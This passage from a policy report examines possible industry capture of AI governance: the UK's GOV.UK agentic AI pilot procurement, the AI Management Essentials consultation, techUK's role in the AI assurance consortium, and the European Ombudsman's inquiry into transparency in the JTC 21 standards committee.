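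### From the notice to the pilot

The tender followed on 18 August 2025 under the same procurement number, as DSIT's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025).

| | March notice | August tender notice |
|---|---|---|
| First users | People aged 16 to 34 choosing education, apprenticeships or careers | People entering or re-entering work |
| Firms sought | Developers with their own models; others only with a partner | "Suitable organisations", with any conditions in the procurement portal |
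| Procedure | Competitive flexible procedure | Open competition below the value threshold |
| Contract value | £0 | £0 |
| Planned dates | May 2025 to May 2026 | October 2025 to October 2026, with a possible extension to April 2027 |
| Basis for judgement | Value, technical feasibility and deliverability of the pilot | A technical evaluation, with details in the tender pack |
| Safety criteria in the notice | None | None |

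The tender notice did not repeat the preference for firms with their own models, but DSIT may not have dropped it. Two days earlier, in the UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*, ministers had asked "frontier AI labs" to lend specialists for six to twelve months.

The cost also reduced the number of bidders. techUK's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025), a public briefing issued 11 days before bids closed, described the work as a 12-month pro bono pilot and acknowledged that this was "limiting participation". If a bidder had to lend five engineers who each cost £150,000 a year, the pilot would cost it £750,000. A large developer could accept that cost in exchange for a strong position in government work, but a small integrator might be unable to afford it.

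techUK told smaller firms that paid contracts would probably follow for integration, security, and "evaluation and testing frameworks", among other things. A separate contract for testing could have given DSIT a check on the main supplier. techUK noted that these plans still needed approval. DSIT did pay for some related work, awarding a £99,000 contract for cloud engineering on its "GOV.UK Agents initiative" to Mthree Corporate Consulting in January 2026, according to DSIT (2026). The published description of that contract mentions no safety testing.

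Anthropic won the pilot, and PublicTechnology's *Government brings in Anthropic and Meta to support service transformation* (2026) reported the agreement on 27 January. Anthropic called the assistant one of the first major results of its work with DSIT since the February 2025 memorandum. The competition was open to other firms, and the government has also signed memoranda with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so Anthropic's earlier memorandum and its win do not show that DSIT rigged the competition. The notices do not show how many firms bid, so the advantage of an early start is hard to judge.

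The Act's safeguards may not have applied in full. Its duty to exclude a supplier with an unfair advantage applies to "public contracts", a term that generally leaves out contracts below a set value, and DSIT valued this one at £0. In March 2026, DSIT's official record of the procurement listed the two notices above but no award. The likely reason is that the government publishes contracts worth more than £12,000, according to a minister's written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). A free pilot can therefore leave less of a public record than a small paid contract, even if it gives the supplier a good chance of winning a contract for a national service.

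DSIT's safety requirements are also unclear. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised in August 2025 to proceed only if the technology proved safe and reliable, but did not say how officials would measure either. Officials had some experience to draw on, because the Government Digital Service (GDS), then part of DSIT, had tested a separate product, GOV.UK Chat, with more than 10,000 users. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists safety, accuracy, reliability, speed and trust among the things GDS measured.

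In March 2026, the minister Ian Murray was asked about the new assistant's effect on user satisfaction, call volumes and accuracy. He replied that the pilot would end soon and that the final report would consider "accuracy and value" (Parallel Parliament). He did not mention safety, but the question hadn't either, so the omission proves little. Two days later, another minister was asked whether the memoranda contained measurable deliverables. In a written answer, the minister pointed to their published text and cited the Anthropic assistant as an example of progress.

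The public record ends there, with the pilot unfinished. The award criteria were in the tender pack and neither notice contained safety criteria, so a researcher cannot tell from the notices whether suppliers' advice made the safety requirements stronger, weaker or simply clearer, and cannot complete the four tests for capture. A fuller record exists for the Department for Education's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme* (2026), whose entry links to an early engagement notice and includes notices of the award and contract details.

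Ministers have described a clearer baseline for security. In a written answer in June 2026, DSIT said that the UK had worked within the European Telecommunications Standards Institute on EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI, and that the government puts security schedules into contracts. The government was still considering how to assure specific products. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system, requires suppliers to provide "relevant AI and security evidence" and assesses it against security requirements, according to UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). The council's benefits assistant could pass such a security check and still give 100 residents a week the wrong answer.

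### AI Management Essentials

The government also considered asking AI suppliers across the public sector a standard set of questions. In November 2024 DSIT opened a consultation on AI Management Essentials (AIME), a free questionnaire for firms that develop or use AI. DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2024) says the questionnaire covered internal processes, risk management and communication. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it assessed how an organisation worked rather than its products. Completing it would be voluntary, but DSIT said it might build the questionnaire into public procurement.

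techUK had a part in the tool before the public saw it. DSIT first tried a prototype in three pilots with industry organisations, then held three workshops, for regulators and policy makers, for government departments, and for small firms "via techUK". An association can find a room full of small firms much faster than a ministry can, and a tool meant for them needed their comments. It also has some say over which firms hear about the meeting.

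On the day the consultation opened, techUK (2024) welcomed the tool as part of "a crucial step in building an AI assurance industry in the UK". Sue Daley, techUK's director of innovation, promised to work with members and the government to refine the tool. The statement dealt with the tool's general promise rather than its details, which the councils addressed in their reply to the consultation.

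In *DSIT Consultation*, the Local Government Association, which represents English councils, and three networks of public-sector managers and technology staff argued for a much stronger tool. They wanted DSIT to make it mandatory across public procurement. They wrote that councils were buying in "a market rife with inflated claims", and objected that a supplier could answer yes or no without supplying evidence. They asked for graded answers, supporting documents and, for high-risk uses, outside verification. They also proposed a certificate for firms that completed the tool and a public list of those firms.

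As buyers, the councils had practical knowledge that officials lacked and sellers would have less reason to volunteer. They explained that existing suppliers often add AI to a product during a contract, so there is no new tender in which the council could ask questions. They also found it hard to get information from large suppliers, although DSIT had designed AIME mainly for small ones.

Their proposals would have reduced council staff's work and moved costs to suppliers, so councils had an interest too. They accepted that checking every submission would take resources, and suggested that joint purchasing bodies organise outside checks for high-risk products.

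Other respondents took positions between these two. In *Our response to the consultation on AI Management Essentials tool*, CIPD, the professional body for human resources, found the tool clear but wanted more help for small firms if it became part of procurement. The University of Southampton's *Responsible AI UK Response to the AIME Tool Consultation*, from a national research network, asked for more precise terms and wider coverage, including of accountability.

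DSIT received 65 responses. According to its *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026), an "overwhelming majority" agreed that putting the tool into procurement would encourage good practice, and respondents noted that self-assessment would need some form of audit. Most also thought requiring the tool could harm competition by burdening small firms. Many believed DSIT could solve this by phasing in the requirement or reducing it for small firms and small contracts.

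The consultation closed in January 2025, but industry had another chance to comment that summer. The technology association techUK advertised a half-day workshop at which DSIT would present the responses and collect views on a revised version, with the stated goal of meeting the needs of start-ups and small firms. The notice did not limit attendance to techUK members, but a council officer who did not follow techUK's events could easily have missed it.

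On 6 February 2026 DSIT announced that it would not publish AIME, and so would not require it in procurement. It had concluded that one tool could not suit firms of every size and role, and promised simpler guidance for small firms that use AI. The councils got neither the requirement they had asked for nor a voluntary questionnaire they could have adapted for their own tenders.

This outcome saved suppliers some work, but the evidence that industry captured the decision is weak. Respondents mostly liked the tool, techUK had publicly supported it, and DSIT gave a reason that fits the comments it reported. However, DSIT did not explain why it rejected the remedy many respondents had suggested, which was a requirement that applied only to large contracts. That would have spared most small firms while covering the large suppliers that worried councils most. Publishing the individual responses,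 with organisations named, would show who opposed that option and whether any of them sold AI to the public sector.

### Opposed interests within one association

techUK's enthusiasm for a tool that might have added work for its members makes more sense in light of the assurance market. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), published with the AIME consultation, estimates that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK and together added about £1.01 billion to the economy. It forecasts that this could reach £6.53 billion by 2035, a figure Daley repeated in techUK's welcome. Growth on that scale would require about 18.5% a year for 11 years.

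DSIT's document is inconsistent about what the forecast assumes. The minister's foreword makes it depend on government action, but the main text reaches £6.53 billion by assuming that the growth of the previous five years continues, even if many current barriers remain. On the main text's assumption, the market could reach that size without any new policy, so the figure is weak support for new policy. In September 2025, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* gave a new forecast of more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to AI adoption. That would require growth of about 30% a year.

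Whichever forecast is more accurate, much of the assurance firms' income would be a cost to the firms they assess. Suppose the government required an outside audit of 200 AI products it buys, at £30,000 each. Auditors would gain £6 million in sales, and the product suppliers would have to bear this cost or pass it on to the public. The auditors might ask for an audit every year, while the suppliers might prefer one every three years or a questionnaire they could complete themselves.

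techUK speaks for both sides. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes its role as representing companies "building, buying and deploying AI", and also as connecting the makers of assurance tools with the firms that use AI. It cannot simply argue for fewer requirements, as a critic of industry might expect, because some of its members would lose business. A recommendation from techUK is therefore a compromise among members, and officials who see only the result cannot tell which group gave way.

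Some firms both develop AI and sell assurance. Of the 524 suppliers, DSIT classed 225 (43%) as AI developers, 182 as diversified firms, 84 as assurance specialists and 33 as firms that had adopted AI and did the assurance work in-house. A developer that sells a testing tool may welcome a rule that every AI product needs "assurance", because the rule would increase sales of its tool. The same developer may oppose a rule that the assurance must come from an independent firm, because that could open its own products to outside inspection. The independent specialists would want the second rule most, but they are mainly small businesses, with about £0.36 billion of the £1.01 billion market.

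More assurance does not always benefit the public. The government's roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report which found that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. A procurement rule that required councils' suppliers to buy such a tool would expand the assurance market without making residents safer.

### The consortium on AI assurance

In its September 2025 roadmap, the government proposed creating a profession to improve the quality of AI assurance. Officials considered certifying individual practitioners, certifying methods such as bias audits, and accrediting firms. They chose to start with individuals because the market was too immature for the other two approaches, and they left certification of AI products out of the plan. A consortium would do the groundwork.

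It launched in June 2026 with DSIT's support. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, chairs it. techUK, a trade association, leads its Industry Advisory Group and gathers the views of industry, whereas NIST recruits organisations directly into its own AI consortium. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, and the government's AI Security Institute lead related work on measurement.

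The consortium has three tasks for its first year:

- write a voluntary code of ethics for people who work in AI assurance
- set out the skills and competencies that different assurance roles need
- map the data and other information that assurance firms need from their clients

These should prepare for a professional certificate, probably starting with AI auditors. The skills framework could then determine who qualifies. If it required a degree in computer science and five years of audit work, it would favour large professional-services firms and exclude a lawyer or disability specialist who is good at finding unfair outcomes. If it required very little, buyers would learn nothing from the certificate.

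The code of ethics will need to deal with conflicts of interest. For example, an auditor who also advises a client on its AI system could end up checking the results of their own advice. A ban on doing both for the same client would make audits more independent but would stop consultancies from offering a useful combination of services. The code is voluntary, so an auditor could ignore it unless clients or a later certification scheme required compliance.

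Access to information divides the industry most clearly. Assurance firms told the government that they often cannot see enough of a system to assess it. According to the roadmap, clients may hold information back because they want to protect trade secrets, put delivery first, or do not recognise the risks. Some also fear that sharing too much would make their systems less secure, a legitimate concern if an auditor stores the material insecurely.

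With a test account, an auditor of the council's benefits assistant can ask it questions and count the wrong answers, but may choose mostly routine questions. Records of real conversations would show that a fifth of residents' questions are complicated and that most of the errors occur on those. The auditor would also need the supplier's record of updates to confirm that the tested version was the one residents were using. If the consortium listed only a test account and the supplier's written policies, audits would be cheap and quick, but could entirely miss the problem with complicated questions.

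The consortium will not make binding rules on access in its first year. Its map is meant to inform later best-practice guidelines, and the government promised only to "explore levers" to put those into effect. Even so, the map, which techUK's group is well placed to influence, will probably become the starting text for any later rule. The group could bring together an auditor who needs conversation records and a developer who knows how to remove residents' names from them. It could also settle on a short list that nobody strongly opposes. Publishing members' separate views alongside the group's joint advice would help outsiders tell which it had done.

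BCS has a motive to recommend certification because it could later sell or run a certificate. It had called for the registration of AI assurance professionals before the government chose this approach, and techUK credits it with certification expertise, which is a good reason to involve it. Contributors to BCS's *AIME AI Management Essentials consultation* also included the founder of an AI consultancy and an independent consultant. BCS published their roles with the reply, so readers can take possible interests into account.

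The government's role became less certain when it broke up DSIT six weeks after the launch. It moved AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, and GDS to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) does not name a department to take over DSIT's support for the consortium.

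## Safeguards and what each can do

Safeguards against capture address different problems. Publishing a committee's membership would tell outsiders who is on it, but a hospital statistician who cannot afford to attend its meetings would still need a grant, and neither measure would show who proposed a clause. The European Ombudsman considered several possible safeguards in case 1974/2025, an inquiry into how the Commission oversees the writing of the AI Act's standards.

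### The complaint about JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory first questioned the Commission in December 2024, while finishing its report on the committee's membership, and met officials in January 2025. On 12 May it sent them a paper in which an outside lawyer argued that standard-setting must follow the rule of law. The same day it asked for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which was writing the quality-management standard.

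The group complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July, before the Commission had answered that request. On 28 August, the Commission's digital department replied that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The group could have asked for a review of this answer but did not.

Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. The Commission had told the group that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it, and Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the Court's rulings. *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* lists the 13 questions she put to the Commission. She also asked to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations.

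The European Commission replied on 12 February 2026, four weeks after the deadline. It now accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and checking the final texts, but not for their technical content. The table lists the group's four demands with the Commission's answers.

| Demand | Commission's answer |
|---|---|
| Publish the experts' affiliations | It has no such list, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert |
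| Make consultants declare their interests and clients | The conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups do not suit standards committees |
| Publish minutes and working documents | It must refuse access, because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC |
| Improve the balance of interests | It already pays grants, requires reports on participation and encourages public authorities to join |

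On 30 April 2026 Anjinho wrote to the Commission's president that the Commission's reply had clarified how officials monitor the committee and try to include more groups, but that transparency remained unresolved. Her letter, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), also points out that, contrary to what the reply might suggest, the Court had found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished standards but had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission could legally require more openness and how it would handle requests for such documents.

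Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's summary, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and was working to involve more of civil society. She still urged it to use the means it had to encourage those bodies to be more transparent, and made several suggestions. Her office announced the result two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

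The headline and the finding are compatible, since an institution can meet the standards of good administration and still have room to improve. In the release, Anjinho asks the Commission to "ensure" action by the standards bodies, but in the summary she only wants it to encourage them. An Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, so neither version obliges anyone to publish anything. The summary describes the suggestions only in general terms and contains no endorsement of the group's call for expert-group rules.

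The Commission has some means to act on them. It writes the requests for standards, so it could ask for a breakdown of experts by employer in the progress reports it already requires. It could also attach conditions to the grants it gives CEN and CENELEC. The two bodies could refuse such a request, but they would find it harder to avoid a legal duty if the law due to replace Regulation 1025/2012 included one. During the inquiry, the Commission also obtained documents and other information from the standards bodies for Anjinho's team, so the fact that it doesn't hold a document is less of an obstacle than it sounds.

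### Affiliations, clients and minutes

Publishing records helps mainly by providing evidence of whether a firm had an interest in a clause, what the firm did to shape it, and whether the committee had a good reason to agree. It does not stop the firm from shaping the clause.

If JTC 21 made its accuracy rule for melanoma software easier to meet, the records it published would determine what an outsider could learn.

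| Published record | What an outsider might learn |
|---|---|
| Experts' employers | Six of the fifteen active members work for software firms |
| Consultants' clients | A melanoma software firm pays two more of the fifteen |
| Minutes without names | Someone objected that the stricter rule would reject good products |
| Signed amendments, with the committee's reasons | One of the two consultants proposed the change, and the committee declined a cancer registry's offer of 900 more cases without giving a technical reason |

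The employers' names alone would prove little. Including the clients would raise the count from six, a minority, to eight, a majority. Only the last record is relevant to whether there is a better explanation than capture.

A list of the experts' employers would take little work to compile. National standards bodies appoint the experts, and three of these bodies already publish the membership of their own AI committees. CEN also collects much of the material for its yearly report to the Commission through an online survey of the national bodies (CEN, 2026), and the survey could include a question about employers. The Commission cited data protection as one reason for not sharing minutes, but a list could give the number of experts from each organisation without naming the experts.

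Public lists do settle basic facts, since nobody disputes the headcounts for those three committees the way people dispute JTC 21's. But industry held at least half the seats on all three, so publishing the lists did not by itself produce balance.

Clients are harder to declare because a consultant may have promised a client confidentiality and would have to give up either the contract or the seat. Limiting the declaration to clients who develop or sell high-risk AI would reduce the problem, but it would miss consultants who expect to sell compliance advice once the standard is finished.

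Publishing minutes makes committee members less candid. An engineer whose remarks may appear in a newspaper might clear every one with the company's lawyers, or settle the matter by telephone before the meeting, and the public minutes would then contain very little. Publishing each written amendment with its sponsor and the committee's reasons would avoid much of this, since members could still talk freely in the room.

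Experience elsewhere gives some support for this middle course. NIST's signed comments show who asked for what. But the companies' influence was much easier to trace in the EU's code for general-purpose AI models, whose drafters also recorded the reasons for a change.

Writing down reasons takes time, and JTC 21 is already late. At ten minutes each, recording reasons for the 400 requests before its risk-management group in December 2025 would have taken about 67 hours. The committee could require written reasons only for changes that affect a pass mark, a test method or a definition.

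### Whether disclosure would shut out AI providers

The European Commission's main argument against applying expert-group rules to JTC 21 is that the committee would lose the people it most needs, because the rules would exclude every company that provides AI systems, along with its technical experts. Members of expert groups, which help the Commission prepare laws and policies, must declare that they have no conflict of interest. An engineer whose employer sells melanoma software could not honestly declare that when working on an accuracy standard.

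There is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest. JTC 21 is short of people who can draft standards, and only the firm that built a model may know some of what the committee needs to know, such as why the model fails after an update.

But Corporate Europe Observatory had asked for rules "similar to" those for expert groups and had spelled out what it meant in four demands. None of them would have removed a provider's engineer from the committee. The engineer would only have had to declare an employer, and a consultant a client. The Commission's only comment on disclosure itself was that someone would have to assess how it would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model, which is a reason to do that assessment.

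Rules can therefore require disclosure without requiring exclusion, and there are steps between the two. A committee could let the engineer explain the problem and propose wording, but assign the editing to someone whose employer does not have to meet the clause. UK procurement law likewise treats exclusion as a last resort.

Even under this milder rule, if only about fifteen people do most of JTC 21's work and eight of them work for firms, the other seven would have to edit every disputed clause. Some consultants might also leave rather than disclose their clients' names. The committee could try the rule on a single draft, such as the new accuracy document, before applying it to the others.

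### What confidentiality protects

Under CEN and CENELEC's internal rules, working documents "should not be made available outside the bodies cooperating" in their work. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) is meant to open the process to more people, but it too notes that all current projects are subject to confidentiality requirements and refers readers to their national standards body.

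These rules partly protect income from selling standards. Experts assign CEN and CENELEC the rights to exploit their contributions, and the two bodies' national members sell the resulting documents. If late drafts were free, people could use them instead of buying the standard. The Public.Resource.Org judgment has already weakened this business for finished standards cited in the Official Journal, because the public can now request them.

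The commercial argument is much weaker for a list of employers or meeting minutes, because no firm could use either in place of the standard. But the Commission gives the same answer for minutes as for drafts.

On 7 May 2026 Anjinho rejected similar reasoning in another case, finding maladministration in the Commission's refusal to release a report by the social network X on the risks of its own platform. According to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*, she objected that the Commission had relied on a general presumption of non-disclosure instead of assessing the report individually. Applying the same approach to JTC 21 would mean considering what harm releasing each kind of document could do. A draft might stay private until the public enquiry, while the list of employers was published immediately.

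The parallel is limited because the Commission held X's report, whereas CEN and CENELEC control access to JTC 21's folders. Five officials in the unit that supervises the AI Act can open the folders with a personal login, but a right of access to the Commission's documents may not cover what they can read there. A duty on the standards bodies to publish would avoid this uncertainty.

### Balanced membership

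Membership rules are meant to stop one interest from outvoting or outlasting the others. The Commission says that firms are the main users of harmonised standards and that drafting them requires highly technical people. It also relies on softer measures, such as the wording of its request for standards. The European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that this request contains strong references to inclusiveness and to expertise in fundamental rights.

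JTC 21 has had a task group on inclusiveness, proposed by ETUC and Small Business Standards, since January 2023. The task group surveyed the committee's members and then suggested several ways to make the work more inclusive. Those suggestions are on the committee's closed platform, so people outside JTC 21 cannot check whether it has adopted them.

Limiting firms to a third of JTC 21's more than 200 experts would change little if they still supplied most of the fifteen who write the text. National bodies would also still hold the votes. A limit on the share of editors from any one sector, or on the number of national delegations that one company's staff may lead, would address industry influence more directly.

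A quota on membership would not help the imagined committee that depended on its three industry drafters, because outsiders already had the majority and lacked only the knowledge to check the draft. A quota would be more useful for the committee with an industry majority, where industry members could block a shared test set without persuading anyone else.

There is little evidence that a balanced membership improves a standard. The members of Working Group 2, whose convenor represents small firms, agreed on a quality-management text that followed the Act more closely than ISO/IEC 42001 does. But the Commission had already found the ISO definition of risk unsuitable, so the membership may have made little difference.

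### Public funding

Grants address the form of information capture that Wagner describes, in which groups with little money drop out because the work never ends. The EU pays four organisations to represent weaker interests in all standard-setting, including for AI. The amounts below are the European Commission's yearly averages. The last column shows how many staff each grant would fund at €100,000 a year per post if the organisation spent it on nothing else.

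| Organisation | Interest | Average grant per year | Posts at €100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | 16.5 |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | 13.7 |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | 8.3 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | 3.7 |

The total is about €4.2 million, enough for 42 posts to cover all European standards, but it must also pay for coordinating members, publicity and reports to the Commission. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC described the AI work alone as a full-time job, which would take more than a quarter of ETUC's notional posts.

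The grants do seem to help the organisations participate. The Commission's 2025 evaluation of the standards regulation found that the grants offset most of the four organisations' costs, and that the organisations became more active in technical discussions as funding rose between 2015 and 2023. However, new laws also created more work for them over that period, so the increase in activity may not be due to the funding. More activity also does not necessarily mean more influence. ANEC's contribution to EN 18286 from the start is a better sign of influence, although only successive drafts would show what it changed.

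Funding does not give these organisations a vote. They told the evaluators that scattered participation at national level weakened their effect in Europe, and also cited slow procedures, the governance of standards bodies and a shortage of skilled people. Another €100,000 would let ETUC hire one person, but that person could not argue the same case in seven national committees, as a multinational's staff can. Fellowships for individual experts could fill some of the national gaps. The European Commission says the next call from StandICT.eu, which funds such fellowships, will focus on AI and harmonised standards.

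Even with a seat and a salary, a consumer representative without test results would have to rely on the firms' figures. At €20 a person, testing melanoma software on 10,000 ordinary patients would cost €200,000, more than half of ETUC's yearly grant. The €2 million trial on 100,000 patients would use almost half of what all four organisations receive. Some of the money might do more good if it paid for independent trials whose results every member could use.

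### Official review

Officials reviewing a standard can object that it departs from the law's purpose without having to prove who caused the departure or why. Such review has the best record of the safeguards in use. The Commission's objection kept ISO/IEC 42001 from serving as the quality-management standard, and JTC 21 rewrote its cybersecurity draft after officials listed its faults.

The timing of the Commission's review seems to matter. The Commission says that when it relied on outside consultants, problems commonly emerged only when a standard was ready for citation, and the standard was then rejected or revised again. For the AI Act, its own officials comment while the committee is still drafting. This takes up staff time, but correcting a draft early is less disruptive than sending back a finished standard that firms are waiting for.

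Officials can do less to check a standard against the law when the law's most definite requirement is "appropriate." To reject a lenient accuracy standard, they would need evidence from outside the committee.

The Ada Lovelace Institute has proposed a public benchmarking institute that could provide such evidence. It would address questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers badly, and add more substantive standards to the committee's work on procedures and documents. For melanoma software, it could keep a secret set of cases and measure every product's recall in the same way. Officials would then depend less on what firms chose to tell them. The new body would need hospitals' cooperation and new cases whenever the old ones leaked, and firms would probably lobby over its choice of tests.

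### Common specifications and the limits of standards

The Commission can also replace the committee's text with its own. Under Article 41 of the AI Act, it may adopt common specifications where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, and a provider that follows them gains a presumption of conformity. This power challenges the premise that only firms know enough to write the requirement.

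The Commission has so far been reluctant to adopt common specifications. When the standards fell behind schedule in April 2025, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Euronews (2025) that it might consider "temporary alternative solutions" to guide providers. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications but could issue guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if it assessed a finished standard as unsatisfactory. Guidance would be quicker to produce but would not give providers a presumption of conformity.

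The Commission's power to write its own text may be useful even if the Commission never exercises it. A firm gains less from delaying or weakening a standard if officials can write a stricter text themselves. The threat works only if the firm believes officials could carry it out, and announcing that they have no plans to do so makes it less credible. Building a small drafting team would cost money but make the threat more credible.

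Public authorities would still need firms' knowledge if they wrote the requirements themselves. Even the independent drafters of the code for general-purpose AI models held separate workshops with the companies, which got some of the changes they wanted. Common specifications could face the same pressure, with fewer engineers involved to notice an unworkable clause, but a public authority would at least be answerable for the result.

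Some critics want firmer limits on what standards may decide. Under the EU's system of product standards, EU institutions are supposed to make the political decisions, while standards bodies settle only technical matters. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that the AI Act in practice hands political decisions to the standards bodies. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) proposes changing Regulation 1025/2012 so that laws could not use standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights. BEUC also wants laws to be detailed enough to leave standards bodies little room for interpretation.

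Removing value judgements from standards and leaving them to legislators would answer the objection that engineers have no special authority to decide how much a missed cancer matters. Legislators would then have to make many decisions they have so far avoided, for uses as different as medical diagnosis and recruitment, and revise them as the technology changes. If they didn't, each provider could be left to make its own value judgements.

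The two kinds of decision are also hard to separate, because the choice of test cases can undermine a threshold set by a public authority. Suppose the law required melanoma software to find at least 90% of cancers and left the test method to JTC 21. If the committee allowed archive cases, a product that found 95% of cancers in those cases but only 82% in ordinary clinics would pass.
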